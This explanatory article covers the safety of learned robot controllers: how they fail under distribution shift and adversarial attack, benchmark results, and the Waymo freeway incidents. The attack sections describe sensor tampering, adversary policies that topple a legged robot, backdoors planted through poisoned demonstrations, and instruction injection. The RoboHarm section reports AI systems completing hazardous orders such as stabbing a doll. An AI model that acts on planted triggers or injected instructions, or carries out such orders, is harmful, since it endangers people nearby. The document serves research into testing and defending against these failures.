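# Learned robot controllers in unknown environments and under attack, and how sparse human feedback can make them safer

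## How a learned controller works, and what counts as unsafe behaviour

A robot controller converts sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers have traditionally written that conversion by hand, as equations and rules for one machine doing one job. Rachman, Lemon and Brady note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that most robots in use today still work that way, repeating a single task such as spray-painting cars. A learned controller replaces the hand-written conversion with a function, called a policy, that a computer fits to data.

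Policies let robots do tasks that are very hard to program directly, such as tying a bow or picking a loose part out of a bin. But nobody has written down what a given policy will do in an unfamiliar situation. People can supply some of the missing judgement by watching the robot and stopping it or briefly taking over, and researchers want to know how little of this help is enough. Small error rates add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

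### One control step

A neural network, called the policy, can fly a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) through a gate. It takes in an image from the drone's camera and a short history of the drone's motion and commands, and computes four numbers: the total thrust of the rotors and the rate at which the drone should turn about each of its three axes. The rotors respond, the drone moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image from the new position. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used a policy of this kind in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*.

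A robot arm moving a cup follows the same loop with different numbers. In the simulation used in *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the arm receives eight numbers fifteen times a second: a target position for each of its seven joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

The state *x*ₜ is everything about the robot and its surroundings at time *t* that affects what happens next. Feldman and colleagues describe one of their simulated quadcopters with nine numbers, three each for position, orientation and velocity. The observation *o*ₜ is the part of the state that the sensors measure, and it usually leaves out useful information. For example, a single photograph of a gate shows little about how fast the drone is approaching it. The policy π turns the observation into an action *a*ₜ, and physics, with some randomness, turns *x*ₜ and *a*ₜ into the next state *x*ₜ₊₁.

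A rollout is the sequence of states *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in one complete run, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, becomes unsafe or runs out of time. The unsafe set, *A*, contains every state that a person would judge unsafe. The error state is the rollout's first state in *A*. Feldman and colleagues end the run at that point, so in their data the error state is also the last one.

### Training by imitation and by reward

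Most policies for robot arms come from imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the recordings yield pairs of observations and actions. The demonstrator can also be a program. The gate-flying policy, for example, copied a planner that had access, in simulation, to the drone's exact state, mass and thrust. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning, adjusts the network to maximise the sum of log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible given the recorded observations. The sum has no term for reaching a goal or staying safe, so training favours resemblance to the demonstrator, and any caution in the policy has to come from the recordings.

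Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The policy acts, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A common reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability of success, and a careless route to the goal gets the same reward as a careful one. Trial and error on a physical robot is expensive and can do damage, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field. Much of this training therefore happens in simulation.

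A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl", and outputs commands that move a robot. Its visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, its language model combines these with the instruction, and its action decoder produces the commands. Training usually starts with images and text from the web and continues with robot demonstrations. One widely used collection has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The web data is a large part of why a VLA model can often handle objects that appear in none of the demonstrations.

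These models are moving into factories. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its VLA model could control an entire humanoid robot. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate in a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The company did not disclose the number of trials, and a success rate does not measure whether the robot behaved dangerously, either when it failed or when it succeeded.

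### Motion in chunks

From one observation, most large policies output a chunk, a sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out part or all of it before the policy takes in anything new. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large training effort of recent years has used chunks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stretches without a fresh observation last as long as half a second to a second. At fifteen commands a second, that is roughly seven to fifteen commands based on one observation.

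Executing actions in chunks keeps the arm moving while a big network computes its next prediction. It also makes motion smoother, because successive predictions can disagree slightly and chunks reduce the number of switches between them. Chunks also mean fewer decisions, each of which is a chance for a small mistake to feed into the next one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunks prevent such mistakes from growing exponentially, provided the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away without correction.

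Zeng and colleagues think chunks help mainly by carrying forward part of a demonstrator's plan. Human demonstrators remember what they were doing, pause on purpose and commit to plans, whereas most policies receive only the last one or two images. Delay cannot be the only reason, because chunks help even in simulators that pause while the network computes. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies a long enough history, the advantage of chunks disappeared, and the policies that took a new observation at every step did best. Lazzati and colleagues found a related pattern in recordings of people doing 90 simulated tasks, where a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. They attribute part of the benefit of chunks to an averaging effect like that of combining several models, so the explanation is not settled.

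A chunk is a safety risk because it is what Li and colleagues call a "blind spot". If a hand reaches for the cup after the chunk has begun, the arm continues as planned. Some dangerous events are short enough to begin and end within one chunk. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined simulated runs that broke a limit on contact force and found that the longest period above the limit typically lasted 200 milliseconds or less. Shorter chunks alone may not fix this. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into policies' actions and found that neither looking again nor continuing the chunk consistently shrank them. Policies seem to need specific training to recover from deviations.

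### Task success and safety

A rollout can miss its goal, break a safety limit, or include something that a particular person finds unacceptable. Studies often merge these outcomes, though any of them can occur without the others.

If the arm reaches for the cup, closes its gripper a centimetre short and then hovers until the time limit, the task has failed, but the cup, the table and everyone nearby are unharmed. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the instruction is to move a coffee can onto a plate, and a bottle is resting on the can. The arm lifts the can, the bottle falls, and the can arrives on the plate. An ordinary benchmark counts this as a success because it checks only where the can ends up.

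Fan and colleagues measured how often this happens on two existing sets of simulated tasks, one at a tabletop and one in a kitchen. They left the tasks unchanged and added physical limits, including these: no contact force above 200 newtons, no shifting of bystander objects by more than 5 millimetres, and no tilting of a carried object by more than 15 degrees unless the task requires it. Across 18,000 runs, 22% of the successes and 58% of the failures broke at least one limit. On the tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each was still unsafe in 18% to 28% of its runs. The two whose training included reinforcement learning were no safer than the rest.

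Luo and colleagues found a much worse rate, with about 71% of successful runs unsafe. But they built each of their 97 tasks around a trap like the bottle on the can, so their figure measures how policies handle traps. Fan and colleagues' figures are a better guide to ordinary tasks. There is less evidence from physical robots. In a small pilot on a real arm, Fan and colleagues checked only two kinds of limit and found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

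A low rate of violations can also mislead. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the policy that left the fewest hazards at the end of its tasks also completed the fewest tasks, about 11%. It may have looked safe mainly because it seldom got far enough into a task to do harm.

The limits are judgement calls. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. These violations may have been avoidable, or the task may require contact that the limit forbids, in which case the limit is wrong for that task.

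Physical limits also miss harms that depend on what an object is and who is involved. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests on a real arm with a VLA model whose robot-specific training had covered only safe tasks. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of matched hazardous ones. In the tasks about handing something to a baby, it completed 89% of the safe versions and 82% of the hazardous ones. The hand-over has the same structure in both versions, and the danger depends on the object and who receives it, so a cap on force or tilt would do little to prevent harm.

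### Why the unsafe set is usually unwritten

In that last case, nearly everyone would agree on what counts as unsafe, and one could at least try to write it down as a rule. Often one can't write such a rule, and Feldman and colleagues give three examples, each hard for a different reason.

A surgical robot should touch soft tissue without injuring it. How tissue deforms varies with the organ and the patient, so a formula for acceptable contact would need a tissue model that nobody has. It is obvious when a robot arm drops something, but not what in the camera images led the policy to a poor grip. The cause may be a reflection or an unusual angle, and an engineer can't forbid images that she can't describe. The speed of a drone flying near people is easy to measure, but one person is comfortable at a speed that alarms another, so *A* differs from person to person. A state description without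 velocity would be useless here, since it would be the same for a slow pass and a fast one.

Even where a rule can be written, a robot may be unable to apply it. Luo and colleagues wrote rules for their 97 tasks, and their automatic checks agreed closely with people who watched the videos. But the checks relied on exact positions, contacts and velocities from the simulator, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. When the researchers spelled out the hazard in the instruction ("Do not move the coffee can until the bottle has been safely relocated"), the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%.

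Alternatively, a person can watch rollouts and mark the moment when one becomes unsafe. The error states collected from these marks, called stop labels, take the place of a written definition of unsafe behaviour. The meaning of a label depends on what the person was watching for. In the gate experiment, the annotator stopped the drone when they judged that it had veered too far to make it through the gate, so those labels record an expected task failure, whether or not the drone was about to hit anything.

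A policy can take a robot into the unsafe set because its surroundings differ from the training data or because someone attacks it. Researchers call the first case distribution shift. For example, the policy can give wrong commands when a gate stands in evening light or when a cup is of a kind that no demonstration included. In the second case, an adversarial attack, an opponent causes wrong commands deliberately and can search for the policy's weak points. The attacker may put a printed patch in view of the camera or tamper with the instruction. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can also poison a small fraction of the training demonstrations, which can plant hidden behaviour while the policy still performs its normal tasks well.

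## Environments the controller does not know

Training data cover a limited range of situations, and a deployed robot soon meets situations outside that range. The data may be demonstrations used to train a policy or runs used to set an alarm's threshold. In the second case, a distribution shift can void the alarm's guarantee.

### What can be unfamiliar

Suppose somebody bumps the camera above a table, so that it views the scene from ten degrees further to the left. The cup, the arm and the table have not moved, so the same commands would still work. But the policy may compute different ones, because the image it receives, the observation *o*, is now unlike those in its training data, even though the state *x* is familiar. Evening light or a dirty lens can have the same effect.

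When the dynamics are unfamiliar, *x*ₜ and *a*ₜ no longer lead to the usual *x*ₜ₊₁, so the robot's commands have unusual results while the image can still look normal. A floor may be slippery, or a load heavier than usual. To hold a 250-gram box by friction, two fingers must each press with about 2.5 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and about 4.9 newtons if it is 0.25. Boxes with these two coefficients may look the same on camera.

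In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect danger in a simulated task where one robot arm picks up a box and hands it to another. An imitation-trained policy controls both arms. The box's mass and friction are unknown, so it may slip or overload the motors. Their method first simulates the whole hand-over with a best guess for mass and friction, and finds the moments with the smallest safety margin. It then recomputes only those moments, one time step each, for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction, and averages the risk, weighting each combination by its probability. If the average is too high, the robot makes a small probing movement to learn more about the box, or switches to a fallback.

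This saves a great deal of computing, but each recomputed moment starts from the state that the best-guess box would have reached, and a much heavier box might have put the arms somewhere else by then. The average can also hide a small chance of a bad slip. The method handles only unknowns that an engineer has already named and given a probability.

An unknown hazard is an obstacle or a rule that was absent from training. The dangerous objects that a model handed to a baby in the *HazardArena* tests are examples. A moved camera or a slippery box usually causes tasks to fail, but an unknown hazard may leave the success rate unchanged.

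### How small errors grow

A policy can also cause a distribution shift itself, even in surroundings identical to those it was trained in. A drone that turns slightly too far on its way to a gate then sees the gate from a position that few demonstrations contain. Its next command is therefore a little less reliable and may carry it further from the demonstrated path, where there is even less training data. Behaviour cloning does not penalise this drift, because it scores each action on the recorded observations and ignores where that action leads.

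Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose that a run lasts *T* steps and that, in situations the demonstrator would have reached, the policy picks a wrong action with probability at most ε. Each step that goes wrong adds 1 to the damage.

Up to its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situations that the demonstrator would have met, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε. After it, the policy may be somewhere the data never covered. In the worst case it never recovers, and the mistake costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps, that is, the current step and all later ones. Adding up over every possible time of the first mistake gives

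expected cost ≤ ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows in proportion to ε*T*².

An arm that receives fifteen commands a second needs 300 for a twenty-second task. With ε = 0.001, it makes 0.3 mistakes per run on average. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, an average run would have 0.3 spoiled steps. The bound allows an average of up to 45, or 15% of the run. For a forty-second task it allows up to 180, so doubling the length quadruples the number of steps that could be spoiled.

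Real policies often do better than the worst case, which assumes that the policy never recovers from a mistake. If the arm always gets back on course within a second, a mistake leads to at most fifteen bad steps. The expected number of bad steps in the twenty-second task then falls to at most 4.5 and grows in proportion to *T*. A method called DAgger aims for this linear growth by collecting the demonstrator's corrections in the states that the policy itself reaches. The bound also counts every departure from the demonstrator as a mistake, although passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right. For larger error rates, such as ε = 0.01, the bound carries no information because it allows 451 bad steps in a run of 300.

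The physics of the system also affects how errors accumulate. In a simple example, each step adds one millimetre of position error and multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor. After 100 steps, the robot is about a centimetre off if the factor is 0.9, ten centimetres off if it is 1, and 2.6 metres off if it is 1.05. A stable system, in the sense used earlier for action chunks, has a factor below 1.

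The bound is too optimistic in one respect, because its error rate ε covers only situations that the demonstrator would have met. Moving the camera can raise the error rate from the first step, and the calculation then no longer applies.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the performance of VLA models drops when the scene changes. It starts from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a particular bowl and putting it on a plate. The best models succeeded on these tasks more than 97% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* keeps the tasks but makes one kind of change to the scenes at a time. The table gives the average drop in performance over ten models.

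| What changes | How it changes | Average drop in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | The main camera moves back, circles the scene or tilts | 62 |
| Robot's starting position | The arm starts with different joint angles | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Images become blurred or distorted | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects appear, or the target object moves | 30 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows vary | 30 |
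| Instruction | A language model rewrites the wording | 25 |
| Background | Walls and work surfaces get new textures | 23 |

Fei and colleagues then generated 10,030 altered tasks for a public benchmark. They ran four models on them and sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often the models succeeded.

Results varied widely between models. When the camera moved, UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while π₀-FAST's fell by only 19 points. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA model, succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

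Two of the smaller drops are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Several models coped well with extra objects but did much worse when the target object itself moved, so they had probably memorised where to reach. Rewording the instructions also seemed to do little harm, but on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

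*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a physical arm. The researchers trained models to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres, then asked them to rotate the banana. Two strong existing models performed the trained tasks almost perfectly but failed to rotate the banana. The researchers' own model, which processes the object's location separately from the skill, rotated it reliably.

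The worst case in the ε*T*² bound applies when a policy never recovers from a mistake. Changing an arm's starting position helps test how realistic this is, because an arm that starts with unusual joint angles is in much the same situation as one that has drifted there by mistake. The model π₀ fell from 94.2% to 6.6% in this test, so the assumption of no recovery was close to true for some 2025 policies.

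Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. Two changes together reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each change alone preserved 80% of a model's successes, the pair preserved less than 64%. A robot that moves to a new building faces many changes at once, so tests of single changes probably overestimate how well it will perform there.

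### Scores a year later

By October 2026 the best models had recovered much of the loss. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, a VLA model trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 96.75% of runs on those tasks and 80.0% on the altered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports corresponding rates of 98.2% and 87.8% for a world-action model, which learns to predict the coming video as well as the robot's actions.

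Much of that video, such as the wall behind the table, stays the same whatever the robot does. ΔWAM's training therefore uses a second model to predict the video for eight slightly altered versions of each demonstrated action. Training penalises errors more heavily where those predictions differ, because those parts of the video depend on the action. Without this extra penalty, overall success was 79.0%.

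| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | π₀.₅ | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 65.7 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9 | 60.8 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
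| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Reported overall | 69.6 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

The figures for OpenVLA-OFT come from the finished benchmark and differ by a few points from Fei and colleagues' first tests.

ΔWAM's overall score does not match its category scores. Weighting the category scores by the number of tasks that Ma and colleagues count in each category gives a total of 82.8%. The same calculation for π₀.₅, an older VLA model, gives 85.6%, almost exactly its reported total, so the ranking of the two is doubtful. The progress on starting positions is much larger than this discrepancy and suggests that policies can learn to work from starting positions that were not used in any demonstration.

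Camera changes remain hard. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, ΔWAM succeeded in 92.2% of unaltered runs and 19.1% of runs with a changed viewpoint. In a test on physical robots that moved cooking ingredients, π₀.₅'s average progress score fell from 0.73 under standard conditions to 0.10 with a different tabletop background, while ΔWAM's fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Each score averages only three trials.

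All the benchmark figures measure task success in simulation. They do not measure harm, and Fan and colleagues found that a high success rate does not rule it out. LIBERO-Plus also leaves out some kinds of unfamiliar conditions. None of its seven changes alters an object's weight or friction, or introduces a new rule about what the robot must not do.

### Training on varied scenes

The standard defence is domain randomisation. During training in simulation, engineers randomly vary properties such as colours, lighting, camera position, mass and friction, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of these variations. Each training run draws a set of properties θ from a distribution *p*(θ), and training maximises the average performance over those draws.

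Training on randomised scenes works well for variations that the designers include. Ma and colleagues trained six versions of ABot-M0 on two-armed tasks in a mixture of clean and randomised scenes. All six did nearly as well in randomised test scenes as in clean ones, with gaps of less than one percentage point. They point out that this does not show how a policy trained only on clean scenes would perform in randomised ones.

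Fei and colleagues tried a related remedy on their own benchmark, training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs that they generated in varied scenes. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, well above any of the 2026 scores in the table, but success from changed starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated system produced the extra runs and the test scenes, so the camera result shows robustness to a kind of change the designers had anticipated.

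Randomisation covers only conditions that engineers have thought of and the simulator can represent. Because training maximises average success, rare conditions have little effect on the result. If one training scene in a thousand has an icy floor, a policy that falls over on ice every time loses only a tenth of a percentage point of average success. A good average also doesn't show that the policy can withstand a disturbance an opponent chooses to make it fail.

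### Searching for hard scenes

A program can search for scenes that make a policy fail instead of drawing scenes at random. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a search, called RALLY, in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*. Their policies are ordinary computer code rather than neural networks. A language model writes the code, which calls tools for locating objects and moving the arm. Both people and another language model can read it.

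The search runs for eight cycles. In each cycle, a second language model reads the policy's code and the records of its runs to find a weak point. For example, if the code locates an object only once, at the start, the model might propose a scene in which the object moves halfway through. It tries several candidate scenes and selects one where the policy fails. The first language model then revises the code, and RALLY keeps the revision only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one.

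For each proposed scene, the searching model gets a score of

(1 − *s*₀) × max(0, *s* − *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the policy's success rate in that scene before the revision and *s* is the rate two cycles later. A scene where success rises from 20% to 90% earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A scene that the policy handles already earns little, and one that it never learns to handle earns nothing.

Yoo and colleagues ran the search on standard LIBERO scenes and tested the final code on three benchmarks of altered scenes, including LIBERO-Plus. Across four systems for writing robot code, average success rose by 14 to 20 percentage points. Two of the systems reached 90.5% on LIBERO-Plus, but this figure averages over tasks and is not directly comparable with those in the table above. The gains carried over to a physical arm putting a can in a box. When the box moved during the run, the original code failed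 in all 20 trials and the revised code succeeded in all 20. When something hid the can from the main camera, successes rose from 0 to 14 out of 20 trials.

In a comparison on twelve tasks, revising the code on randomly drawn scenes lowered average success by 0.3 points. A searching model that saw only the records of runs raised it by 2.5 points, and one that also read the code raised it by 14.8. This suggests that RALLY's advantage depends on readable code, and a neural network has nothing comparable to read. The comparison is not a fair test of domain randomisation, which uses thousands of scenes rather than a handful.

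Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the search needs written guidelines about what to vary, that the simulator limits which scenes it can build, and that revisions cannot repair the tools for seeing and moving. The scoring rule also makes the search less useful for judging safety. If two scenes with the same type of change score almost nothing, RALLY stops proposing that type. This saves effort when the aim is a better policy, but it drops the conditions that the policy cannot learn to handle, which a person deciding where to allow the robot would want to know about. RALLY counts a run as a failure only when the task fails, so its search does not target scenes in which the robot completes the task but behaves dangerously.

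### Driverless cars in a closed freeway lane

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions.

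Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones in May. A spokesperson for the department told KQED, for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to those in May. In June the company had recalled 3,871 cars. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs's *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible reasons for the spring incidents: the cars might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards, or fail to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault could enter a closure even if it had correctly recognised it.

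Neither Sataua nor KQED gives a technical cause for the November incidents, so we cannot assume that closures were missing from the training data. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars later that month because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. The figures also leave out what worried the regulator, because a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone is not counted. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can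 detect and safely respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

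## Deliberate attacks on controllers

Domain randomisation trains a policy on randomly drawn conditions, whereas an attacker chooses conditions to make the policy fail. If only one in a billion sequences of small pushes topples a walking robot, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### The worst case within a limit

An adversarial attack is the most damaging change that an opponent can find within a fixed limit. Take an attacker who tampers with sensor readings. At each step the attacker adds a small error δₜ to the observation *o*ₜ, so the policy computes its action from *o*ₜ + δₜ. If *C* is the number of unsafe steps in a rollout, the attacker's problem is to

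choose δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, … to maximise the expected value of *C*, while changing each reading by at most ε.

The errors do harm only by causing the policy to take wrong actions. The problem has the same form when an attacker pushes the robot or puts an object in front of it, with a limit on the force or on the object's size.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Without these limits, attacking a controller would be trivial, because the attacker could simply black out the camera or destroy the robot.

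Random noise within the same limit can do far less damage than an attack. Suppose a policy computes one command by adding up *d* readings, each multiplied by a weight of size *w*. An attacker shifts every reading by ε in whichever direction raises the command, which raises it by *d* × *w* × ε in total. If the direction of each shift is random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change is only √*d* × *w* × ε. The attack is therefore ten times as strong as the noise with 100 readings, and about 220 times as strong with a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 numbers. Real networks are not simple sums, and the advantage shrinks if a few readings dominate, but the calculation shows why a change too small to matter as noise can matter as an attack. An attacker can also choose when to push the robot, such as when it has one foot in the air, whereas random pushes to the left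 and right tend to cancel over a run.

Researchers cannot in practice try every possible change, so they search for a harmful one. The worst case is at least as bad as any attack they find. Failing to find an attack is only weak evidence that the controller is safe, since a better search might succeed.

### What an attacker can change and know

| What the attacker changes | Example | Access needed |
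|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | A false tilt angle in a walking robot's sense of balance | The robot's software or the sensor |
| Visible objects | A patterned ball on a work table | The robot's surroundings |
| Instructions | Extra words in a command, or printed text that the camera picks up | The command channel or the surroundings |
| Physical forces | A shove, or a tug on one foot | Contact with the robot |
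| Training data | Altered demonstrations | The data supply, before the robot is in use |

Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, an attacker has the network and can calculate which changes to its input would alter its output the most. Anyone who downloads an openly published VLA model has this access to robots that run it unmodified. With black-box access, an attacker can run the policy and see what it does but cannot inspect the network. An attacker with even less access may have only recordings of a robot doing its job.

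An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. For example, the attacker might add demonstrations in which the arm drops whatever it is holding when a yellow sticker is on the table. A policy trained on them may work normally until it sees such a sticker. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one scene in a million, 10,000 test runs have about a 1% chance of including it. More training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. An attacker could also tamper with people's corrections and stop labels, since these are data too.

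### Orders to do harm

A user may tell a robot to do something dangerous. The robot then does harm by working as its user intended, without anyone tampering with the policy's inputs. Robocurve, an organisation that tests AI-driven robots, measured how often robots refuse such orders in its RoboHarm benchmark, published in September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the tests. Three AI systems, each controlling a pair of physical arms, were given five hazardous instructions, 20 times per instruction. They explicitly refused on safety grounds in 22 of the 300 trials.

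Twenty of the refusals came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, all in response to orders to stab a baby doll. It refused none of the other four tasks, and it completed 16 of 20 trials with a can of compressed air and a burner. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 trials, including 17 of the 20 with the doll. MolmoAct2, a VLA model, completed only six tasks, but it cannot refuse in words, and much of its apparent restraint was clumsiness.

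Several instructions did not state the danger, so the system had to infer it. For example, the arms had to stab the object that was not the bread, or pour two containers into one cup when only the labels identified the contents as bleach and ammonia. The benchmark used one wording per task, and its records do not fully establish what was in the containers or whether each appliance was switched on. It therefore measures whether a system will attempt a task that looks hazardous, under a small set of conditions.

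A robot that refuses a harmful order to pick up a knife can still fall over when someone falsifies its tilt reading, and training it to withstand false readings does not teach it to refuse harmful orders. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) separates the two problems in RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. One category tests refusal of harmful tasks, and another tests injection, in which an outsider slips instructions into what the system reads. The six general-purpose models tested, including Astra, generally had high rates of harm.

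### A field-proven robot on flat ground

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete study of an attack on a physical robot. It attacked a policy that controls ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy was trained by trial and error in simulation, with random noise and disturbances, and it rarely failed in the real world. It had already controlled the robot in caves and on snowy mountains, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots underground.

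Shi and colleagues trained a second policy, called an adversary, to make the first one fall. Every 0.02 seconds the adversary received the same observation as the walking policy and chose the next disturbance. They kept the disturbances within limits that a robot might plausibly meet at work:

- Commands to walk at up to 0.5 metres per second in any direction and to turn at up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second.
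- Errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation.
- Forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step, which ruled out abrupt jumps. The 3-degree limit came from a test in which the robot walked across a flat indoor floor under motion-capture cameras, and its own estimate of its orientation was wrong by almost 3 degrees at worst. The adversary could not alter the joint-angle readings, because those sensors have almost no error.

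The adversary toppled the simulated robot on flat ground using only hostile commands and orientation errors. The same attack destabilised the physical robot, and the researchers stopped the test just before it fell, to avoid damage. They applied no forces to the physical robot, because they could not reproduce them accurately. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality.

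Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in ordinary operation is "non-negligible". The measured error was close to the error that caused a fall, which supports some concern. But the attack also needed hostile commands and precise timing, and ordinary sensor error is uncoordinated. The experiment shows that the robot has a narrow safety margin against an attacker, but provides little evidence of how often it would fall by accident.

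Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance could topple the robot, but any two of the three together could, so the policy would have passed tests of each kind separately. In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before making it fall.

Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with random pushes in simulation, using a simpler walking policy that received no visual information about the ground and moved the robot forward at 0.4 metres per second. They limited pushes on the robot's body to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time.

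People did not do much better than the random tests. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simple policy with joysticks, and only three succeeded. Those three needed between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an adversary that was also limited to slow changes needed 1.4 seconds. This matters for any scheme that relies on human feedback, because people may be poor at finding the conditions that lead to a fall, even though they recognise a fall as soon as they see one.

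### Repairing the policy and attacking again

Shi and colleagues then continued training the field-proven policy in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's attacks in 5% of cases. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious.

New adversaries could not topple the repaired policy in simulation, or on the physical robot even while an operator added disturbances by hand. This was true with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, whereas 3 degrees had been enough to defeat the original policy. The physical robot also became steadier on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. It followed commands about as accurately as before, with its average speed error changing by at most 0.008 metres per second.

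Shi and colleagues tried to repair the simple policy by training it on an adversary's attacks. They let this adversary push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but never to the other. A new adversary that could push in any direction then toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes towards the side left out of training. The researchers made this gap on purpose, so the result shows that a repair can protect against only the attacks used in training, not that every repair fails.

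Training with random disturbances helped less than training on attacks. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary limited to the same force still toppled it. Training that policy further on attacks raised the force needed to topple it.

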